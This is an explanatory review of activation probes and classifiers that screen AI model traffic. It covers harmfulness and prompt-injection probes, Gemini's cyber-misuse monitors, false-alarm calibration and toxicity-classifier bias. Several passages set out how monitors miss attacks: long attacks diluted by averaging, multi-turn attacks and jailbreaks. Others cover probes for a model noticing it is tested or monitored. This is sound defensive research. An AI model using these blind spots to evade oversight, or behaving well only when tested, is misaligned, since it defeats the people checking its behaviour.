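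For that third experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests, changing their phrasing and sentence structure but keeping their harmless meaning. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Because the meaning stayed harmless, the probes must have been responding to the phrasing. Wang and colleagues call this an instructional pattern, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the phrasing mattered.

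The error rate on cleaned requests does not estimate the false positive rate in ordinary use. Each cleaned request is a near copy of a prompt from a collection the probe had learned to flag, and some of the substitutions are odd enough that few users would write them. XSTest is a more natural test and includes harmless questions about killing Python processes. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless questions, so alarming words also raised the probes' scores.

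### The combinations missing from training

Sorting the prompts by harm and wording shows why the original test missed all this.

| | Worded like the harmful training prompts | Worded differently |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | In training. Accuracy above 98% | Absent from training. 0% to 43% caught (HarmBench and AdvBench) |
| Harmless | Absent from training. 8% to 37% correct (cleaned requests) | In training. 83% to 100% correct (paraphrases) |

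In the training data, harmful requests were always written in a particular way and harmless ones never were, so the probes probably gave some weight to both harm and writing style. The held-out examples followed the same pattern, so testing on them could not show how much a probe relied on each.

The figures in the upper right cell come from different probes, which were trained on BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. HarmBench and AdvBench also differ from those collections in topic, so wording may not explain every missed request. Paraphrasing the harmful requests while keeping them harmful would have been a cleaner test.

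Wang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Probes on the middle layers of three models caught 32% to 46% of AdvBench, about as much as probes on the last layer. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the support vector machine on the cleaned requests, with accuracies of about 23% to 30%. Probes on models without safety training failed in much the same way.

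### Probes for whether a model recognises a test

The same problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Developers want to detect this because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only during tests. To train such a probe, researchers usually contrast questions from standard benchmarks with users' messages to a chatbot. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four answers labelled A to D.

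Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its format. She used an AI model to rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions and took the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark as casual test prompts, so her data covered all four combinations. She then trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one using the usual contrast and the other using all four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

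| | Usual contrast | All four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first probe's predictions followed the format in every cell. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without the benchmark template had almost no effect.

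The second probe's success is weaker evidence because the probe could have learned to recognise the sources of its examples. Its test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples, and all the casual test prompts came from one dialogue benchmark. The opening line of a dialogue may also well give a model no reason to suspect a test, in which case the first probe's 0% in that cell is not an error.

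In another audit, a researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the researcher removed one tag from the prompt. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed it. However, the tag was also the model's evidence that it was being monitored, so a probe that detected the model's belief would have fallen to 0.50 as well. The probe could have scored 1.00 by detecting either the belief or the tag, and distinguishing between these explanations would require prompts that indicate monitoring in some other way.

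Matching the prompts more closely removes the difference in format. The 16 pairs of prompts used to build the probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) share their style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. But *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that the choice of that wording can still determine the result. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and added all 36 combinations to identical tasks. Each combination gave a probe direction, which Noël scored by how well it separated a standard set of test and deployment prompts.

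Earlier studies that used such scores disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël could produce either answer on four Qwen models by changing only the wording of the prompts for ordinary use. With the announcement of a test unchanged, this moved the correlation between score and model size from −0.82 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The standard prompts also differed in format, since the test examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. Directions built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

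### How far the failure is due to narrow training data

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their data don't establish this, because each probe was trained on only one harmful and one harmless collection, with at most 500 prompts from each. Such a probe cannot separate harm from the style of a collection.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. This suggests that the probes missed information that the models could use when asked. The researchers did not report the models' results on the cleaned requests or XSTest, so the comparison leaves out the hardest cases.

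In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tried both broader training data and a question. They gathered 13 benchmarks of attacks and ordinary chat and tested each probe on a benchmark left out of its training. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench. This isn't directly comparable with the catch rates of Wang and colleagues, but it is far from a complete failure. David and Fomin also cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on left-out datasets than on familiar ones.

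David and Fomin then followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama and 0.032 on Gemma, but by only 0.006 on Qwen, where the probe's score was already close to the maximum. On HarmBench, Llama's score rose from 0.81 to 0.91. An instruction to sort inputs into classes "A" and "B" worked about as well on Llama and Gemma, so the gain did not come from alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harm itself.

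### Comparing probes with word counts

A word-count classifier that matches a probe on familiar data may do much worse when the vocabulary changes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than a probe on test sets that differed from the synthetic training data.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested whether probes rely on wording by changing the vocabulary of the test data. They trained probes on one Qwen model and transferred them to a smaller one without using any labels for the second model. For comparison, they trained a classifier on word frequencies with all the available labels. On the standard toxicity test, the word classifier had an AUROC of 0.904 and the probe 0.951. When they removed every test example that contained any of the 50 most predictive words, the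 word classifier fell to 0.751, while the probe scored 0.969. On a third test, in which toxic and harmless texts had similar vocabularies, the word classifier scored 0.706 and the probe 0.852. The probe's drop from the standard test to the third was about half as large as the word classifier's.

For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the word classifier instead did better than the probe, both on the standard test (0.982 against 0.934) and with matched vocabulary (0.828 against 0.778). Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 most telling words, so removing the prompts with those words left no jailbreaks to test. That benchmark therefore can't show whether a detector would recognise a jailbreak written without them.

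### Adding the missing negatives

Developers can also add the missing combinations to the training data. Kale and Vishwanath did this for prompt injection in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Probes for such attacks usually learn from conversations that contain an attack, where the moment just after the agent reads it is the positive example and other moments are negatives. Injections in the benchmark arrive at predictable points and usually lengthen the text. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

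Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same point in a conversation without the injection, which they call its clean twin, and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. Across six models, the median standard probe flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless notices. After they added both kinds of negative example to the training data, along with attacks in plain text, these rates fell to 17% and 11%. Each kind of negative example mainly corrected the shortcut it targeted. With the same type of classifier throughout, adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but those on notices fell only from 96% to 89%. Adding only the notices cut false alarms on notices to 12%.

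The repair only partly carried over to new applications. False alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the new probes caught 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probes caught 95%. The new probes ranked these attacks above their clean counterparts more reliably than the standard probes did, so much of the loss came from lower scores overall. Google's developers also train on hard negatives, and Kramár and colleagues include harmless questions about past security breaches.

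### When one kind of example covers another

Adding every missing combination would require a lot of data if a probe learned nothing about one kind of conversation from another. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how much probes learn about one kind from training on another. The study covered three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. It used 14 test sets, each a different kind of conversation. Those for high-stakes situations included medical records and chats with a general assistant.

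Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by AI models. A curve fitted to the results gave the half-gain size, the number of examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions.

The concepts differed mainly in how well training on one kind of example prepared a probe for the other kinds. A probe trained on one kind and tested on the rest had a median AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this difference. With conversations from existing datasets in place of generated ones, the share was 66%. The difficulty of learning the concept of following instructions explains little of the gap,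 since the half-gain size was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts when the training examples were of the same kind as the test set.

Describing the kinds to the AI models that wrote the data therefore helped most where coverage was poor. For following instructions, the average AUROC was 0.71 with 590 examples written from a general description and 0.84 with the same number written from a description of all six kinds. For harmful replies, the gain was at most 0.03.

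These results support the view that narrow training data caused much of the failure that Wang and colleagues found, but only indirectly. Checkervarty's probes judged harmful replies, not harmful requests. Three of the four test sets for that concept paired the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that responded only to the topic would have scored at chance on them. Collections of harmful requests seldom control for topic in this way, so the shortcuts in them may be harder to remove.

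Checkervarty also offers a way to estimate how much data a new concept needs. If a concept has K kinds, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others, then

R = 1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − T)

estimates how many examples from a mixed set are worth one example of the kind in question. If one kind fully covers the rest, T is 1 and so is R. If it teaches the probe nothing about them, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For following instructions, with six kinds and a T of 0.59 on conversations from existing datasets, the formula gives 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets with existing conversations, but for only 8 of 13 with generated ones. Developers can calculate it without any deployment traffic, but they have to list the kinds of conversation themselves, and a kind they leave out does not enter the estimate.

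## Cyber-misuse probes in Google's Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results informed the probes that Google deployed. The probes had to handle an unusually wide range of conversations, because Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Requests for help with cyberattacks are also hard to identify, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers, and ordinary programming requests can look similar.

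### Nine test sets and one score

The researchers measured errors on nine sets of prompts. Four were harmless: short ordinary prompts, long ordinary prompts, short hard negatives and multi-turn hard negatives (conversations about security that never become malicious). Five were harmful: short attacks, multi-turn attacks, long attacks and two sets of jailbreaks. The training data contained no long prompts and no jailbreaks, and only 41 of its 3,175 examples were multi-turn attacks.

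To make the long ordinary prompts, the researchers added related public code to users' coding requests until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last block. They then dropped 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data.

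The researchers chose each probe's threshold on only two kinds of prompt, short ordinary ones and short attacks. They took the threshold with the lowest weighted error:

weighted error = the sum of (weight × error rate) over the sets ÷ the sum of the weights

The error rate is the false positive rate for a harmless set and the false negative rate for a harmful one. The researchers gave ordinary prompts a weight of 50, harmful prompts 5 and hard negatives 2. They reasoned that attacks are very rare, so a monitor should almost never flag ordinary traffic but can occasionally flag a harmless security question. They then used the same formula to summarise the results on all nine test sets.

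The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify each request. It omits the two jailbreak sets, in which every monitor missed some prompts.

| | Linear, average | Linear, running maximum | Attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary, flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary, flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
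| Short hard negatives, flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives, flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Published weighted error | 6.2% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

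The first probe missed about one in seven attacks in short prompts, nearly two thirds of the multi-turn attacks, and almost all of the long ones. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would have greatly underestimated how often it missed attacks.

The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments did far better on long attacks. Its weighted error was only 2.6%, but in its weakest results it missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks and flagged 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives. The 11.5% figure is imprecise. The published rates for that set are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that it held 61 conversations and that the probe flagged seven. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 6% to 22%.

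### How the weights hide a weak set

The published error rates don't match the published weights. With the stated weight of 5 for missed attacks, the selected probe's weighted error is 4.2%. The published figure of 2.6% matches a weight of 2, as do the published figures for the other monitors in the table.

With those weights, the two ordinary sets make up 88% of the total, and each of the other seven makes up less than 2%. If the selected probe had missed every multi-turn attack, its weighted error would have risen only from 2.6% to 3.9%. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of 8.8%, about the same as the linear probe with the running maximum.

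In an appendix, the researchers counted missed attacks a fifth as much and chose new thresholds to match. The selected design's weighted error fell to 0.9%, although the design now missed 39% of multi-turn attacks and 10% of long ones. The linear probe that averages over tokens had a weighted error of 1.6%, even though it missed every long attack and 93% of multi-turn attacks.

The heavy weight on ordinary traffic is still defensible, because at a false positive rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary requests would produce 7,000 false alarms. A weighted score can help to choose between monitors when its weights match how much each kind of error matters to the operator, but they need the separate error rates to know which attacks will get through.

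### Why averaging hides a short attack

A probe computes a score for every token and then has to combine these scores into one, a step known as aggregation. The simplest rule takes the average:

score = (1/n) × the sum of w · x over all n tokens

Suppose that harmless tokens score −1 on average, tokens in a harmful passage score +5, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. A 200-token prompt containing a 50-token harmful passage averages +0.5, so the probe flags it. A 900,000-token prompt containing the same passage averages −0.9997, so the probe misses it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the averages of harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than the roughly 0.0003 that the passage adds.

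An attention probe learns which tokens to count most heavily. Kramár and colleagues first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector y. The probe has parts called heads, each with two learned vectors, q and v. Each head computes v · y for every token and averages the results, weighting each token in proportion to exp(q · y). The probe then adds up the heads' averages.

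This weighting can single out a short passage, but in a longer prompt the passage's tokens need much more weight relative to the others. In a prompt of 200 tokens, each of the 50 harmful tokens must weigh 3 times as much as a harmless one for the harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each must weigh about 18,000 times as much. Training only on short prompts does not require a probe to learn such a large difference, which probably explains why the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues at one point attribute the probe's trouble with long prompts to excessive flagging, but in their results it flagged none of the long ordinary prompts.

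### Why a maximum raises false alarms

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower a maximum. But each additional token is another chance for a harmless word to score highly. If every harmless token had an independent chance p of exceeding the threshold, the probe would flag a harmless prompt of n tokens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

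If p is one in 100,000, this probability is 0.5% for 500 tokens and more than 99.9% for 900,000. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real increase is smaller, but the results show the same trend.

The two linear probes in the table give a fairly direct comparison because both learn their weights by averaging over the training prompts. When scoring a prompt, the second probe keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value that average reaches. This cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised the false alarm rate on long ordinary prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. The second probe also flagged three quarters of the multi-turn hard negatives, so it may catch multi-turn attacks largely because it tends to flag any conversation about security.

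The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. If the weights are equal, a window with one token at +8 and nine at −1 averages −0.1, while a window with ten tokens at +5 averages +5. One alarming word therefore matters less than a harmful phrase, and text outside a window doesn't affect that window's average.

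Windows help less when the evidence is spread out. In the multi-turn attacks, the conversation begins innocently and becomes malicious over several turns, so every ten-token window may contain too little evidence to reveal the intent. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar limit in a study of how typing errors affect probes. Combining scores from many positions reduced the loss from errors in one place to at most 0.5 percentage points, but errors scattered through the text still caused a loss of about 3.8 points, even when the scores were combined using attention or a maximum.

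Another remedy is to require more than one suspicious window. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, averaged the eight highest scores among 16-token windows and, during training, penalised uneven scores on harmless conversations. They argue that adding harmless technical examples to the training data is not enough if a few words can still determine the aggregate score. On requests about chemical weapons, they measured a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 81.7%, compared with 70.1% for the Gemini team's attention rule with rolling windows. The rule is less strict than it sounds because neighbouring windows overlap by 15 tokens, so all eight can contain the same word.

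The best rule also depends on the data. In a detection task where no text exceeded 512 tokens, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that reading only the last token worked best. Averaging over all tokens lowered AUROC by 0.099, and taking the maximum lowered it by 0.067. On public datasets where training and test examples came from the same distribution, Kramár and colleagues found that the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, slightly above the selected design's 0.979. The standard test is a fair guide for data like these, but relying on it would have favoured the attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks on Gemini.

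### Combinations that the nine sets leave out

Apart from the jailbreaks, which were all short, the test sets cover seven of the nine combinations of content and format. This table gives the selected probe's error rates.

| | Short | Multi-turn | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, flagged | 0.7% | Not tested | 1.2% |
| Hard negatives, flagged | 6.7% | 11.5% | Not tested |
| Attacks, missed | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |

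The most important missing test cases are long hard negatives, such as a security team's request to review a whole codebase along with its vulnerability reports. The long ordinary prompts contain general code, so the 1.2% false positive rate is weak evidence of how the probe would handle such a request. Short hard negatives had a false positive rate of 6.7%. If a document contained ten harmless security passages, and each independently had that chance of triggering a false alarm, the probe would flag the document about half the time. He and colleagues found that even their stricter rule performed worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

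The sets include no ordinary multi-turn conversations, so it is also unclear why the probe flags more hard negatives in that format. The format may raise the score on any topic, or only when the topic is security. The sets also leave gaps in length, since the short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens and the long ordinary prompts average more than 900,000.

The test changes some conditions together. The ordinary prompts in the training set came from one Google product and those in the test set from another. The prompts used to set the threshold were unrelated to coding, while the ordinary test prompts were all about coding. The selected probe's false positive rate on short ordinary prompts remained low despite both changes.

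Kramár and colleagues chose their probes using fewer kinds of prompts than they used in the final test. For each design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on short ordinary prompts and short attacks. This method could easily miss problems on other inputs. One design that used a maximum flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82.1% of long ordinary prompts. Another copy of the same design often did much better on the full test, and the researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might have identified it.

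### Training on long prompts

The direct way to improve a probe on long prompts is to train it on them. Doing this with the attention probe cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but raised the false alarm rate on long ordinary prompts from 0% to 1.2%. Training also cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to load them in pieces.

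The selected probe came close to this result with short training data alone, missing 3.0% of long attacks. The new aggregation rule therefore handled long prompts with far fewer resources than training on them required. Neither method solved the multi-turn problem. The attention probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks after training on long prompts, which fits Checkervarty's finding that training a probe on one kind of example doesn't always prepare it for another. More multi-turn training data might help, since the probes had so few multi-turn examples.

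The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers tested both used a form of maximum. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and 32% of multi-turn attacks. Its long-context results are weaker evidence than the selected probe's, because AlphaEvolve received scores on some long prompts during the search.

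### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can also handle the clear cases and leave the rest to a language model, which takes more compute to run. In such a cascade, the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends those in between to the language model to judge.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every request to the language model. They then move requests to the probe, working inward from the highest and lowest probe scores. At each step, they choose the end that adds less error for each language model call avoided. Error can fall at first because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

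The best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The reduction in error is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers chose the best operating point using the test results.

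A cascade can correct a probe's error only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. A probe that averages over tokens gives a long attack nearly the same score as harmless code, so the attack may never reach the language model. The language model must also do better than the probe on the cases it receives. Flash missed half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, but wrongly flagged more of the multi-turn hard negatives.

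The other prompted models also did poorly on some test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attacks and 21% of multi-turn attacks. Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of long attacks and flagged a quarter of short hard negatives. The researchers tried eight other instructions on short ordinary prompts and short attacks. Compared with the original, some reduced false alarms and others reduced missed attacks, but none reduced both.

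### What a certified false-alarm limit assumes

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised weighted error. An operator may instead want a guaranteed limit on false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out what such a guarantee requires.

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a probe will flag no more than 5% of harmless cases. The operator scores a calibration set of m harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. More than 5% of harmless traffic can score above this threshold only if all m cases came from the lower-scoring 95%. The probability of that is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. A limit of 1% requires 299 cases. With a larger calibration set, the operator can set the threshold at the second-highest score or lower and catch more attacks.

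The guarantee assumes that the operator fixes the probe in advance, that the calibration cases are independent and that harmless traffic in use comes from the same distribution as those cases. The operator must also count alarms in the same unit, such as steps or whole tasks, during calibration and use. If a monitor checks ten steps of a task and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks. False alarms can compound in the same way when a system checks each request for several categories of harm.

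Gao tested such limits on false alarms with monitors that predicted whether an AI agent would obey prompt injections in the output of its software tools. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and it counted as a false alarm if a monitor flagged any of the safe attempts. With 100 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, the main activation probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), and a monitor that also used the text did so on 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of the probe raising 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, but Gao does not establish which difference between the sets caused the excess.

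Gao's activation probes stayed within both the 5% and 10% limits in two other settings, recognising high-stakes inputs and predicting refusals. But a monitor can meet a limit and still miss many positive cases. On high-stakes inputs, the monitor that combined activations and text had an AUROC of 0.96, yet caught only 64% of positive cases at the threshold for the 5% limit.

### How a joint shift breaks the limit

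The selected Gemini probe's error rates show how a change in traffic can break a limit. Suppose an operator calibrates a threshold on general traffic, then offers the same model to security professionals, who ask more about security and hold longer conversations. The traffic shares in this table are invented.

| | Flagged | General traffic | Security service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 99% | 40% |
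| Short hard negatives | 6.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 11.5% | 0% | 30% |
| Overall false positive rate | | 0.8% | 5.7% |

A certified limit of 1% would hold for the general traffic, but with the same probe and threshold, the rate on the security service would be nearly six times that limit. If only the topic changed, with 60% short hard negatives and no multi-turn conversations, the rate would be 4.3%. The effect of changing only the format is unknown because the researchers did not test ordinary multi-turn conversations.

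A larger calibration set from the old traffic would not solve this. The Gemini team's validation set included 8,283 short ordinary prompts. If those prompts were independent, they were enough to certify a limit of about 0.04%, but only for similar traffic.

Real traffic can differ from curated prompts by a similar amount. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for several detectors of attack prompts so that each would flag 5% of the instructions in Dolly. A linear probe on Llama-2 then flagged about 20% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on other prompts from real users brought the false-alarm rate closer to 5%.

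A limit can allow for a shift, but it may then be too loose to use. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a bound based on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the old and new harmless traffic are a distance ε apart, a limit of α becomes α + ε. In the example, the share of short ordinary prompts falls from 99% to 40%, so ε is at least 0.59 and the 1% limit rises to at least 60%, although the actual rate is 5.7%.

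An operator could instead let the threshold adjust itself to keep the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) finds that this controls false alarms under any shift, but also compensates for slow changes of every kind. If attacks gradually became more common, the threshold could rise with them and the number of alarms would stay the same.

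## Toxicity classifiers and guard models when topics and categories overlap

Shortcuts were a problem for online comment filters years before companies began to screen chatbot traffic. Abusive comments often name the group they attack, so a classifier trained on them can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. It then flags harmless comments that mention the group.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, traced the problem to the training data. They trained a classifier on 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect toxic comments, meaning comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.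 If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 3% × 9.6% / 0.5% = 58% of the training comments containing the word were toxic.

An ordinary test could reveal little of this, because only about one comment in 200 contained the word. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote templates, some toxic ("I hate all ...") and some harmless ("... people are just like everyone else"), and filled them with identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences. Every term appears in the same templates, so a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms.

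### Adding harmless examples

To repair the classifier, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced the data separately at each length. As a control, they trained another version with the same number of randomly chosen passages.

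| | Original | Random passages added | Identity-term passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUROC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed gaps in false positive rate | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Summed gaps in false negative rate | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

A gap is the absolute difference between the error rate for one term and the rate for all terms together. A single classifier's gaps on 51 terms can't add up to more than 51, so the published sums presumably cover all ten copies of each version that the researchers trained. If so, the average gap in false positive rate fell from 14.5 percentage points to 10.4. The repair lowered AUROC on ordinary comments by only 0.001, but it left most of the bias in place.

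### Three AUROCs for each group

A single AUROC for the template sentences doesn't show which groups the errors affect or what kind of errors to expect. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with three AUROCs for each group, and uses "background" to mean the comments that don't mention that group.

- Subgroup AUROC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
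- Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUROC compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value predicts false positives for the group.
- Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUROC compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value predicts false negatives.

On template sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public service for scoring toxicity, had a subgroup AUROC of 0.98, meaning it nearly always ranked toxic sentences with the word above harmless ones with the word. Its BNSP AUROC, which compares toxic sentences with the word to harmless sentences without it, was 1.0. But its BPSN AUROC, which compares harmless sentences with the word to toxic sentences without it, was 0.43, so the harmless sentence scored higher 57% of the time. A tester who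 examined only sentences with the word would have found almost nothing wrong, because the error appears when their scores are compared with those of other sentences.

Jigsaw trained a later version with added harmless examples, and the BPSN AUROC for "homosexual" rose to 0.91. But when Borkan and colleagues compared harmless sentences with one another, those containing "homosexual" still scored higher than those without it in 95% of pairs. An operator who chose a low threshold could therefore bring back many of the false alarms.

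Template tests also understated the bias. The researchers collected 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels and had people mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them, including indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage". About 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on real comments than on templates. The later version improved for most groups on comments under 100 characters, the length of most of the examples Jigsaw had added, but changed little on the whole collection. Even on short comments, it did no better for groups without new examples, such as Black and Asian people. Kale and Vishwanath's additions to their prompt-injection data had similarly narrow effects.

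### Average and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments

These comments became CivilComments, a standard dataset for research on distribution shift that researchers were still using in 2026. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten such datasets, reports that an ordinarily trained language model correctly classified 92.2% of all test comments but only 56.0% of those in the worst group. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the groups as 16 overlapping slices. Each combines one identity with one label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims.

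*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) attributes the gap to classifiers that treat identity mentions as a sign of toxicity. This is plausible, but half of the slices contain only toxic comments, and a classifier that rarely flags anything does badly on those slices regardless of how it treats identity terms. Its average accuracy can still be high because about 92% of the full 1.8 million comments are harmless. Readers need the accuracy of each slice to distinguish wrongly flagged harmless comments from missed toxic ones.

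The gap also doesn't show how much accuracy a typical classifier loses, because *WILDS* consists of datasets chosen because standard models lost a lot of accuracy on them. Each slice covers a single identity, so a comment that mentions two identities counts towards both slices, but no slice isolates the combination. Later research on intersectional fairness addresses this limitation.

Reweighting the training data narrows the difference without new examples. Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Two other methods reached about 66%, which *WILDS* attributes to sampling the minority group more often when applying them. The method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, which favours training steps that help several groups at once, gained about four more points. Its average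 accuracy differed from the standard model's by no more than the normal variation between training runs. Standard training still had the highest average of all the methods compared, so every gain in the worst group came with some loss elsewhere.

Developers who judge a classifier by its average accuracy have little reason to accept that trade, because small groups barely affect the average, as with the chest X-rays. Harmless comments that mention homosexuality make up about 1.75% of the comments with identity labels, so a 14-point gain on them would raise the average by only about 0.25 points. Group DRO also requires a group label for each training comment, so someone has to label the identities first.

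### Dialect, race and gender in the labels

These measurements all assume that the toxicity labels are correct. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, a classifier that reproduces their mistakes will score well in every cell. Such mistakes appear to be common. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and applied them to tweets in African American English and Standard American English. They found evidence of systematic racial bias in the classifiers from all five collections.

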